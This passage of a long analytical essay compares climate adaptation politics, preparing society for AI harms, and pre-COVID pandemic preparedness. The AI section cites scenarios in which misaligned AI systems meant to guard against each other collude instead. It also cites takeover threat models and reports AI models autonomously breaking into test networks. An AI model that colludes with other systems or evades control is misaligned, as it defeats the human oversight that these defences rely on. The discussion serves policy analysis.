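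The Belém goal has such a wide range because governments didn't settle which figure they were tripling. Three times the lowest estimate for 2024 is about $85 billion, and three times the Glasgow goal is $120 billion. At the talks in Antalya in November 2026, developing countries asked for a baseline and a year-by-year path. *Parties clash over adaptation finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that rich countries proposed leaving adaptation finance out of the text. *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge* (Eco-Business) reports that a later draft dropped the $120 billion figure. The talks ended without a decision on it.

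The main political agreement also collapsed. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft without clear commitments on fossil fuels or finance. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network critical of rich countries, blames the EU for insisting on fossil fuel commitments when many developing countries would have accepted the text. Governments did adopt separate decisions on the adaptation goal and national plans, but Chatterjee and Kung consider those decisions weak.

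By 2026, hardly anyone at the climate talks objected to adaptation in principle. Negotiators were arguing about who would pay for it, as they had been in 1992.

### Whether talk of adaptation weakens support for emissions cuts

Climate advocates treated adaptation as taboo because they feared risk compensation, which means taking less care when a remedy makes the danger seem smaller. It is often called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a householder with a good fire policy may stop checking the wiring. On this view, someone who hears about sea walls will worry less about flooding and so care less about emissions.

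The rival idea, risk salience, is that talk of a remedy makes the danger seem real, so people take more care. A person who learns that their town needs a sea wall may realise for the first time that the sea is a threat. Hansen saw something like this at a 2006 workshop in Florida that included fishing companies and tourism businesses. She showed a simulation of the Florida Keys after two metres of sea-level rise and a modest hurricane, with only a few highway bridges and the Key West cemetery above water. The audience asked her to replay it three times, and she later heard that interest in cutting emissions had grown in the area. But the organisers had also shown Gore's climate film the same evening, so it is hard to tell how much her simulation contributed.

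Risk compensation does happen with physical protection. In the late 1950s Burton learned that after engineers built a levee, more people sometimes moved onto the land behind it, so a flood big enough to break through could do more damage than if there had been no levee. But people's decisions about where to live don't show that hearing about levees changes anyone's view of emissions. Researchers seem not to have tested that in an experiment until 2014, when Evans and colleagues found that people who had first answered questions about local sea-level rise, and how to adapt to it, were more willing to reduce their own emissions.

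*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments. In the first, all participants read a news article about the same irrigation technology. One group read that it was efficient, another that it reduced emissions, and a third that it made farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read about drought gave climate change a higher priority than moderates in the other groups, and were more supportive of subsidies for the technology. The second experiment, about air conditioning in public buildings, didn't reproduce that result. Neither experiment showed any sign that learning about adaptation reduced concern about the climate or support for mitigation.

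A larger survey slightly favoured risk salience. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, showed 2,000 Americans an invented newspaper article about a proposed petrol tax. The comparison group read that a failure to cut emissions could end in catastrophe, and the other groups read about what adaptation might cost. Reading about the costs raised support for the tax a little, and specific costs raised it more. But this was a weak test of the fear behind the taboo, because a high price for sea walls is itself a reason to prefer emissions cuts. The people who observed the taboo were afraid the public would hear that sea walls would work.

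In Britain in 2014, researchers gave 800 people a text about either adaptation or mitigation and found that, on average, the two groups' attitudes did not differ. People who had not been very worried about the climate responded better to the adaptation text, while those already worried responded better to the mitigation text. These weak differences suggest that campaigners had a small reason to avoid adaptation when speaking mainly to their own supporters, and a small reason to discuss it when seeking new ones.

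*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025), the most recent of these tests, also checked what people did afterwards. The researchers surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil, and which also store carbon. One group watched a 90-second video about how cover crops could reduce emissions, one watched a video about how they could protect a farm from a changing climate, and one watched nothing. The researchers then asked about support for a national agreement to cut emissions from farming. That autumn they looked up who had applied for a government subsidy for cover crops.

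| | No video | Mitigation video | Adaptation video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the emissions agreement | 54% | 66% | 75% |
| Intended to plant cover crops | 47% | 50% | 50% |
| Applied for the subsidy | 15.4% | 16.8% | 15.6% |

Support was clearly higher after the adaptation video than with no video, by about a third of a standard deviation. Farmers who watched it also worried more about local effects of climate change, as risk salience predicts. But the adaptation video did not do significantly better than the mitigation one, so part of its effect may have come from watching any video about the climate. Only 369 farmers answered the question about the agreement, and the gain came mainly from those who already leaned towards it. The videos made no difference to who applied for the subsidy.

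Byfuglien and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Urban and colleagues, who ran five experiments in four countries. In two of the experiments, people's attitudes to mitigation improved when they thought about adaptation first.

Solar geoengineering should be a harder test because it promises to reduce the warming itself, which makes it a more tempting substitute for emissions cuts than a sea wall is. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested 2,284 American adults in what they advertised as a study of current topics. Everyone read three short texts and answered a quiz on them for small payments. One of the texts covered geoengineering for one group, ordinary ways of cutting emissions for another, and racism for a third. Participants could then keep their winnings or give them to a climate charity.

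About 15% of each group gave to the climate charity. Average support for a carbon tax, on a scale of one to five, was 3.71 among those who had read about geoengineering and about 3.8 in the other two groups, a difference small enough to be chance. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out a change of more than about 0.2 points in support for the tax, and of more than five percentage points in the share who donated. They could not rule out a four-point fall in donations, which would be a loss of more than a quarter of the donors because only 15% donated.

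A much larger experiment, with about 340,000 Facebook users, supported the same conclusion. Messages about geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air mostly left people as willing to support a big American environmental charity as ordinary climate messages did. The exceptions were messages with extreme wording or from extreme messengers.

At least one experiment did find the feared effect. Raimi and colleagues reported in 2019 that Americans who read about geoengineering became less supportive of mitigation, though the size of the drop depended on how the text described the technology. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo list other studies in which support rose or stayed the same. They suspect that differences in method explain some of the disagreement, because no earlier study combined a hidden purpose, a measure of real behaviour and a control for the effect of simply mentioning the climate.

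Overall, the experiments give the old fear very little support, and risk salience only a little more. They are all limited to how individuals react to one short message. Gore and others worried about what governments, lobbyists and newspapers would do with the idea over many years, which no survey can test. A 2022 experiment using a game about a climate disaster comes a little closer. Andrews and colleagues found no risk compensation among players in the role of citizens, but players in the role of policymakers somewhat expected it from them. If real officials and campaigners make the same mistake, they may withhold information to prevent a reaction that the public wouldn't have had.

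### What the other side got right

Once it became harder to deny the warming, opponents of emissions cuts began arguing for adaptation. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith, 2010) gives several examples. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg claimed in 2001 that radical emissions cuts would cost far more than adapting to higher temperatures. Nigel Lawson, a former British chancellor, called adaptation "far and away the most cost effective approach", and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, promoted similar views.

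Even careful advocates of adaptation found that others recast their argument as a case for adaptation over mitigation. In 2008 the Los Angeles Times described Pielke as believing that adapting to warming was cheaper and more effective than fighting it. Pielke replied that a person can strongly support both, but the reporter stood by the story. Oreskes and colleagues accept Pielke's point but add that money and attention are limited, so people will easily hear a call for more adaptation as a call for less mitigation.

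This is a good reason to mention emissions whenever one argues for adaptation, but a weaker reason to avoid adaptation altogether, because advocates' silence left the subject to Lomborg and Lawson. The Facebook result also suggests that the messenger matters more than the topic.

Adaptation has limits too, and the people who wanted to rely on it alone tended to ignore them. In de Bruin and colleagues' model, the cost of adaptation rises so steeply that it is never the best policy by itself. Hansen, who has worked on adaptation for two decades, calls Lomborg's argument "patently ridiculous" and thinks unchecked warming would change the planet too much for people to adapt.

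Oreskes and colleagues also pointed out that planners didn't know what to adapt to. Climate models gave similar results for the planet's average temperature, but planners needed to know about local conditions such as a town's rainfall, and the models of the time divided the world into squares 100 to 500 kilometres wide. In 2007 the IPCC published a map that combined the rainfall projections of 21 models. Across much of the American Midwest, the projections differed on whether summers would become wetter or drier, so farmers would have had to prepare for both. The models also couldn't realistically simulate extreme events, such as the rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

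Oreskes and colleagues concluded from this that nobody could say adaptation would be cheaper than cutting emissions. That is a decisive objection to Lomborg's confidence but a much weaker one to starting to adapt, and they themselves wanted governments to both adapt and cut emissions. Plenty of adaptation doesn't need a local forecast. Scientists knew that seas would rise and heatwaves would get worse, and New Orleans needed better levees for the climate it already had. Where the forecast was poor, as with Midwestern rain, planners could still have studied which decisions would be hardest to reverse. Burton wanted people to think about the unstable conditions ahead for a similar reason, so that they would not build levees and sea walls that later proved inadequate.

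### What the delay cost

Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the taboo did, and one would be hard to make because other people were also holding adaptation back. The clearest loss was in knowledge and planning. For a decade or more after the IPCC's first report, very few people studied how societies could prepare, while engineers kept designing for the past climate. Burton gives the example of British railway lines that couldn't withstand a recent heatwave because their designers had assumed the climate of the previous 50 years. A flood barrier that takes fifteen years to build would have been ready in 2008 if planners had begun it in 1993, when the Office of Technology Assessment published its advice, but not until 2025 if they had begun it after Cancún.

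Some of the missing measures were quick and cheap. In August 2003 a heatwave killed about 15,000 people in France, which had no national heatwave plan. The government introduced one the following year. During another severe heatwave in July 2006, epidemiologists estimated that about 4,400 fewer people died than expected at those temperatures, and they credited this partly to the plan and greater public awareness. Climate campaigners did not cause France's lack of a plan in 2003, but if the movement had spent the 1990s asking for such plans, some might have been written sooner.

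The taboo on adaptation can't explain the shortage of money for it. The taboo had largely gone by 2010, yet sixteen years later poor countries still receive about a tenth of what they are estimated to need. Rich governments have remained reluctant to pay even though environmentalists now support adaptation. If environmentalists had changed their minds earlier, poor countries would have had more allies in the 1990s. That might have helped them in the negotiations, but it probably wouldn't have brought them hundreds of billions of dollars.

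Given what people knew at the time, advocates were probably not wrong to oppose large spending on adaptation in the early 1990s. The warming was still small, local forecasts were poor, and emissions cuts needed an early start because they take so long to work. But opposing research and planning for adaptation was a mistake from the beginning, because they cost little, the IPCC had already said that some change was coming, and the countries most at risk were asking for help. That opposition was hard to excuse after 2001, with the United States out of Kyoto and emissions rising.

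Climate advocates could also have tested whether their fear was justified. Pollsters could have made a start in 1992 with a survey experiment on a few hundred people. Instead, the movement relied on a guess about the public for some twenty years, and most of its leaders had dropped it before anyone tested it.

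## Whether AI safety is late in preparing society

By 2024, before AI could do most of the damage they feared, some people in AI safety were arguing for AI policy's version of climate adaptation. Companies, hospitals and governments have been much slower to carry it out, and attackers began to exploit the delay in the autumn of 2026.

### What adapting to AI means

Bernardi and colleagues contrast adaptation with capability modification, which means changing what AI companies build and how it spreads. A company modifies capabilities when it trains a model to refuse requests for malware, or releases it only to approved users. Adaptation takes the AI and its spread as given and reduces the harm that follows. For example, a bank that phones customers before making large transfers protects them from AI-written fraud, whichever model the fraudster used.

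Bernardi and colleagues liken capability modification to cutting emissions, since both tackle a danger at its source. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but that estimate covers only money that rich countries provide or raise for poorer ones. They give no equivalent figure for AI, but observe that most work on the dangers of advanced AI focuses on the models.

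One weakness of the comparison is that criminals can respond to defenses, while a rising sea can't. A criminal who finds one bank well defended can try another. Bernardi and colleagues add that AI's role in a harm is often much harder to trace than that of greenhouse gases or cigarettes.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message written for one person, often to get a password. Researching each victim used to take time, but a language model can do it for thousands of people. Society can respond by avoiding the harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage. The table applies these categories to the theft of a company's secrets, which is the paper's example, and to a financial scam from Bernardi's plain-language version, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

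| Category | What it reduces | Theft of company secrets | Financial scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Number of attempts | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Pass laws against it and visibly enforce them |
| Defend | Share of attempts that succeed | Train staff, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Improve spam filters and warn the public |
| Remedy | Damage from each success | Keep false documents among the real ones, to mislead whoever buys them | Insure or compensate victims |

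Multiplying the three quantities in the second column gives the total loss. If criminals send 10,000 messages a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs £5,000, the loss is £1 million. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve their own quantity, the loss falls to £125,000. But if AI then lets criminals send ten times as many messages, the loss rises to £1.25 million, more than the original loss. Defenders therefore have to keep improving as AI gets cheaper.

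For that reason, Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps: assess the risks, assess the possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. With spear phishing, a government institute might test a new model before release and find that people click on its messages twice as often as on a human's. Researchers could then run a trial to compare staff training with better filters. Companies would adopt whichever worked, and the institute would check whether thefts had fallen before it tested the next model. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. People in AI policy also use "societal resilience" to include withstanding harm and recovering from it.

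Carrying out a known remedy can be the slowest step. Society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood. Cars had been common in rich countries for decades before road deaths began to fall around 1970, helped by seat belts, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the time between learning what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and the day they can do it. The buffer exists because a dangerous ability appears first in an expensive, usually private model and only later in cheap public ones.

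Toner therefore thinks governments can't permanently keep a given ability away from criminals. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants but eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Governments and companies can make the buffer end later or start earlier. If companies keep their newest models private, a dangerous ability takes longer to reach attackers. If researchers forecast the ability earlier, defenders can start preparing before any model has it. The buffer can then be longer than the few months by which open models trail the frontier. For example, OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had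 already begun.

Toner's suggestions for using the time include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Against hacking, she suggests training the people who run power and water systems, and building the best new models into defensive software before attackers have anything as good. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

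She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI brings several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also doesn't offer buffers as an answer to AI takeover, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### The dispute over putting resilience first

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put resilience first. They point to the early internet, when self-spreading worms did billions of dollars of damage. The remedy was better software. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at issuing fixes. The US government tried to restrict encryption software but eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

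They admit that the change was painful. Fifteen-year-olds could take down leading commercial websites, and government help with security might have reduced the damage. They expect AI to be hard on schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies too.

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience mainly for political reasons. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, which feels fair because those companies create the risk. But resilience requires a legislature to find money, agencies to cooperate, and many schools and hospitals to follow guidance. They think the US government is bad at all this. They are probably right, but this is a problem for their own proposal, which relies on the government getting much better at it in the time available.

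The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers an earlier essay in which the same two researchers argued that the best protection against phishing lies outside the AI model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. The AI Futures Project accepts that such measures work while AI is weak or close to human level, but expects them to become inadequate as AI grows more capable. It compares the problem to that of a spy agency, which needs good computer security but also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. A company that relies on very capable AI will likewise need to know whether the AI is on its side.

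The disagreement is mostly about speed. When the AI Futures Project wrote its reply, it expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan reject that forecast. They saw no need to plan beyond a world in which AI is an ordinary technology, because people in that world would be better placed to prepare for the next one. The AI Futures Project replied that waiting would be a mistake even if the danger were decades away. People now wish that earlier generations had built more houses and nuclear power stations and prescribed fewer antibiotics. This is a good argument for starting early on anything that takes a long time, such as securing hospitals.

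The two sides do agree on several measures, including protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of AI incidents.

In January 2026, a research project asked David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, and more than 200 others how to make society resilient to AI. Krueger (2026) answered that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

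This is hard to dispute as a conditional statement, but it doesn't make resilience worthless. If the chance of extinction is 60%, a secure hospital network keeps 40% of the value it would otherwise have, which may still be far more than it costs. Better security could also make a takeover harder, because an AI would have to break into other people's systems to gain control. Krueger is more convincing on priorities, since a campaigner who works on hospital security has less time to campaign for a ban. But most of the people who would secure a hospital are network engineers, who wouldn't otherwise be negotiating a treaty.

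### Which harms people can adapt to

Adaptation depends on meeting several conditions at once. Someone outside the AI system must be able to block the harm and be ready in time. If the defence fails, people must be able to recover and learn from the failure. Defenders who use AI must also be able to rely on it. The table gives a rough judgement of whether these conditions hold for seven harms. It leaves out whether the defence would be ready in time, because that depends on the forecast.

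| Harm | Can others block it? | Can people recover? | Can defenders rely on their AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Election manipulation | Partly | Usually, if necessary by voting again | Mostly |
| Attacks on hospitals | Yes | Mostly, though patients may die | Mostly |
| Engineered pandemic | Partly, by screening DNA orders | Only after many deaths | Mostly |
| Sudden mass job loss | Partly | Less easily the longer it lasts | Mostly |
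| Institutions leaving major decisions to AI | Yes, at first | Only while people can take the decisions back | Doubtful |
| Takeover by a hostile superintelligence | Probably not | No | No |

The case for adaptation is strongest where failures are frequent and small. Banks learn from each fraud, and several countries have rerun elections. A pandemic gives people far less chance to learn by trial and error. Mass unemployment might also be hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues warn that it could destabilise a society and leave it with a harder problem than the initial job losses.

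They also consider what happens if institutions gradually leave decisions to AI, even if nobody intends harm. Companies and governments let AI decide because it seems cheaper or better, then find its work so hard to check that they need AI auditors as well. The suggested remedies include requiring human approval for the gravest decisions and letting government agencies remove a harmful AI from its post, much as competition authorities act against companies. These remedies work only while officials can still tell that something is wrong and have the power to act. Another suggestion is to invest heavily in making AI systems follow people's wishes even where people can't supervise them. This is alignment research, so adapting society to this danger includes changing the AI itself.

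The AI Futures Project adds that AI won't work as a defence against a takeover if the attackers' and defenders' systems are both misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. In one branch of its *AI 2027* scenario, the American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead. The project acknowledges that defence might be possible if some of the systems are trustworthy.

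Ordinary precautions can still stop today's AI models when they misbehave. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Better password security would have helped against several of these models, as well as against criminals. How long such precautions keep working depends on how fast the models improve.

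### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Hacking is the best test of adaptation so far, because experts foresaw the danger and already knew most of the remedies. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. It expected more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but by late September officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks.

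On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. The attackers were using software that security professionals had written to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting AI agents search a network exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little to run. In minutes, they can find a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

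The NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that resilience can work. Most of the security advice was years old, so the finding also shows how little of it organisations had followed.

The reassurance is limited because the NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about. It describes the present tools as noisy and easy to detect, but it would be less likely to notice a quiet attack that defeated good security. Officials may also be seeing the problem late. Victims can take weeks to discover and report a break-in, so attack counts probably lag behind actual attacks, as COVID-19 case counts lagged behind infections. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC reported the rise, experts had still not observed an increase in exploitation to match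 the number of flaws that companies were finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

A week after the NCSC's statement, a British government test suggested that good security practice might not be enough for long. In April an AI model had become the first to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The NCSC reviewed the design, which followed many recommended practices. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

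GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours to solve the UK's hardest cybersecurity test, at a computing cost of $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin found in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the test until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

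The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no human team was defending the network. A real company with alert security staff might have noticed the intruder. But the institute regards the results as a minimum, because the models did original security research that it had not seen earlier models do.

Criminals don't yet have a freely downloadable model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. If open models continue to trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, they will catch up with it between about March and June 2027. The time until then is the adaptation buffer for this ability, and many organisations will spend it on work they should have finished years ago. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and it wants organisations to follow its existing advice faster. According to fromIT's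 *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

The owners of vulnerable systems acted too late, given what people could have known. The official forecast of 2025 concerned known flaws with available fixes, so owners didn't need to foresee GPT-6.2 Astra to prepare. Better preparation wouldn't have stopped every attack, but according to the NCSC it would have stopped most of those seen this autumn.

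### Whether AI safety has a taboo

The shortage of preparation could come from a taboo like the one in climate policy. If AI safety had such a taboo, its funders would probably avoid resilience work and its leading figures would attack the people doing it.

Some money goes to resilience. In 2024 the British government's AI institute offered up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's risks, and in 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The institute favoured alignment, but it did not treat resilience as taboo. In October 2025 OpenAI's non-profit foundation promised $25 billion to be split between medical research and "AI resilience", but did not say how much each would get. These sums exclude what companies spend on their own models' safeguards and what hospitals and banks spend on security, so they don't establish how spending is divided across the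 field.

Staff counts are even harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers worldwide in late 2022 and a projection of 500 by 2025. It puts the number working inside companies at about 125, compared with more than 400 people at Microsoft alone who worked on bias, privacy and fairness in 2024. The Microsoft staff were mostly trying to make AI products behave well, which is different from preparing society for harmful ones.

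The attitudes of people in the field are better evidence. Bernardi's co-authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford, Stanford and RAND, where people work on the dangers of advanced AI, and they presented adaptation as a complement to safer models. Toner addressed her essay to AI safety circles, where she often met the view that only strict control of AI could prevent catastrophic misuse. People who hold that view think other defences would fail, not that they would make people complacent. Krueger's statement is closest to Gore's attack on adaptation, but he too argues that resilience would be useless, in his case against extinction, and doesn't claim that talking about resilience would weaken support for a ban.

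Toner suspects resilience is also neglected because some people who call for tight control of AI are at least as worried about takeover as about terrorists, and resilience does little against takeover. They talk about terrorists instead because it sounds more respectable. If they named takeover as a concern, others could more easily see which measures would help with each danger.

Outside AI safety, the causes of poor preparation are more ordinary. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A hospital that replaces its old computers pays immediately, and if the replacement works, the only result is that no breach occurs. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, says defenders also have less freedom to use AI than attackers do. An attacker loses little when an AI agent crashes a machine by mistake, but a hospital can't take that risk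 with the machines its patients depend on.

AI safety could still develop a taboo against discussing resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, which gives the companies a reason to prefer it to limits on their models. If they start citing resilience as an argument against regulation, as Lomborg and Lawson cited adaptation against emissions cuts, people who want regulation will be tempted to stop talking about it. The organisations that most need help with their security would then lose some of their few advocates.

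## Pandemic warnings before COVID-19

Pandemic risk was never a taboo subject. Presidents and prime ministers talked about it in public, governments ranked it among the worst dangers they faced, and officials held exercises every few years. Yet much of the preparation was still missing when COVID-19 arrived. The United States had let funding and supplies run down, the United States and Britain had not fully acted on the lessons from their exercises, and Britain's main plan didn't suit the virus.

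### What governments had heard

In 2005 President George W. Bush told Americans that once a pandemic appeared it would be too late to prepare. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, collects similar statements from British leaders. David Cameron, then prime minister, said after the Ebola epidemic that the world would face another such outbreak, possibly more aggressive, and that it was "time to wake up to that threat". His successor, Theresa May, told a committee of ministers in February 2017 that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) listed the diseases most in need of research. The list included SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus disease first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012, along with "Disease X", a placeholder for an undiscovered infection.

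The bluntest warning was *A World at Risk*, which the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published in September 2019, three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases. The WHO and the World Bank had set up the board, a panel of 15 political leaders and experts, in 2018. The report warned of a fast-moving respiratory infection that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy.

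The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and Ebola. It found that governments had carried out many of them badly or not at all, and blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which efforts rise with each serious threat and fall when it subsides. The board asked for seven things, including a senior official in every country with authority over preparedness and a system for immediately sharing the genetic sequence of any new pathogen. It wanted progress by September 2020. By the end of that month, COVID-19 had caused about a million confirmed deaths.

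None of these warnings gave a date, so even a minister who believed them had to decide whether to buy masks that year or ten years later. But a laboratory network that takes three years to build is useful only if it exists before the outbreak.

### American money and masks

US funding for preparedness came in bursts. Congress approved about $6 billion for pandemic influenza in 2005 and 2006, when bird flu was in the news, more than $7 billion for swine flu in 2009, and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. Between emergencies, regular budgets shrank. Grants to help states and cities prepare fell from about $940 million in 2002, the year after the anthrax letters, to $675 million in 2019, a drop of about half after inflation. Grants for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to $265 million in 2019.

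Each new emergency response also drew on money left over from the last. In February 2016, as Zika, a virus that causes birth defects, spread through the Americas, President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, and in the meantime the administration took about $510 million from its Ebola funds. In 2018, with the Ebola money running out, the Centers for Disease Control prepared to cut its work on detecting outbreaks abroad from 49 countries to 10, until Congress found more money. That May the White House broke up the pandemic team it had created after Ebola and moved the staff to other offices.

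The national stockpile of masks shows the cycle most clearly. The government used its bird flu money to buy about 100 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. It handed out about 85 million during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. By March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable respirators and 30 million surgical masks, together roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion masks officials thought the country would need in a year of severe pandemic.

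Replacing the 85 million respirators at around a dollar each would have cost about a seventh of the stockpile's 2018 budget. Congress had cut the stockpile's budget by a fifth between 2010 and 2013, but funding later recovered, so lack of money doesn't fully explain why they weren't replaced. The New York Times found that for most of the decade nearly half the budget went to anthrax vaccine. Managers prioritized the vaccine because the government was almost its only buyer, whereas hospitals could normally get masks from any supplier. They gave too little weight to the risk that every hospital in the world would want masks in the same month, when about half of the world's supply came from China.

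A full stock of 3.5 billion respirators would have been much harder to afford. Respirators keep for about five years, so maintaining that stock would have meant buying 700 million a year, which would have cost more than the stockpile's entire budget. Spare manufacturing capacity would have been cheaper. In 2015 the health department paid a company $1.7 million to design a machine that could make 1.5 million respirators a day. The design was ready in 2018, but the department never ordered the machine.

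### Exercises and their unfinished lessons

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, local agencies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One of their 22 detailed lessons concerned care homes, because hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into a social care system that had no room for them.

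According to Hallett, ministers at the February 2017 meeting agreed to consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. Nobody appears to have mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. In March officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, whose work plan left out all three of the ministers' points. By August a senior official was warning that the health department had too few people on the programme. The board planned to finish in early 2018, postponed that by a year, and then did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The ministers' committee never met again after the February 2017 meeting. By June 2020 officials had finished work on 8 of the exercise's 22 lessons.

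The board would have missed its deadline even without Brexit, which is the usual explanation. In 2018 and 2019 the government moved staff from pandemic work to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. Former ministers told the inquiry that this also did some good, because the government hired about 15,000 extra people and learned a great deal about medical supply chains. The Cabinet Office had moved staff between competing demands in at least 32 emergencies since 2009, so interruptions were normal, and a three-year programme had to be able to withstand them.

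Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because it meant there was a structure to get the work done. But the board held no meetings for a year of his time in office.

An earlier exercise, Exercise Alice, was closer to the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2016 it simulated an outbreak of MERS in England that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. They listed 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, a plan to expand testing, and a comparison of the costs of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone and never produced the briefing paper. The body that represents English local councils did not learn of the exercise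 until 2022.

Most of this had been raised before 2016. An exercise during the 2003 SARS outbreak had already raised contact tracing, border health checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Hallett concludes that officials had come to treat exercises and reports as ends in themselves, and recommends that governments publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six.

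The main American exercise came too late for the country to act on all its lessons. Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the organisers estimated that it would infect 110 million Americans and kill 586,000. Federal agencies disagreed about which of them was in charge, states struggled to get supplies, and cities made different decisions about closing schools. The exercise also showed that American factories could not make enough protective equipment. Officials circulated a draft report in October 2019, two months before COVID-19 emerged. That left too little time to build a mask industry. Settling who was in charge required only a decision, but federal agencies were still arguing about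 it in March 2020.

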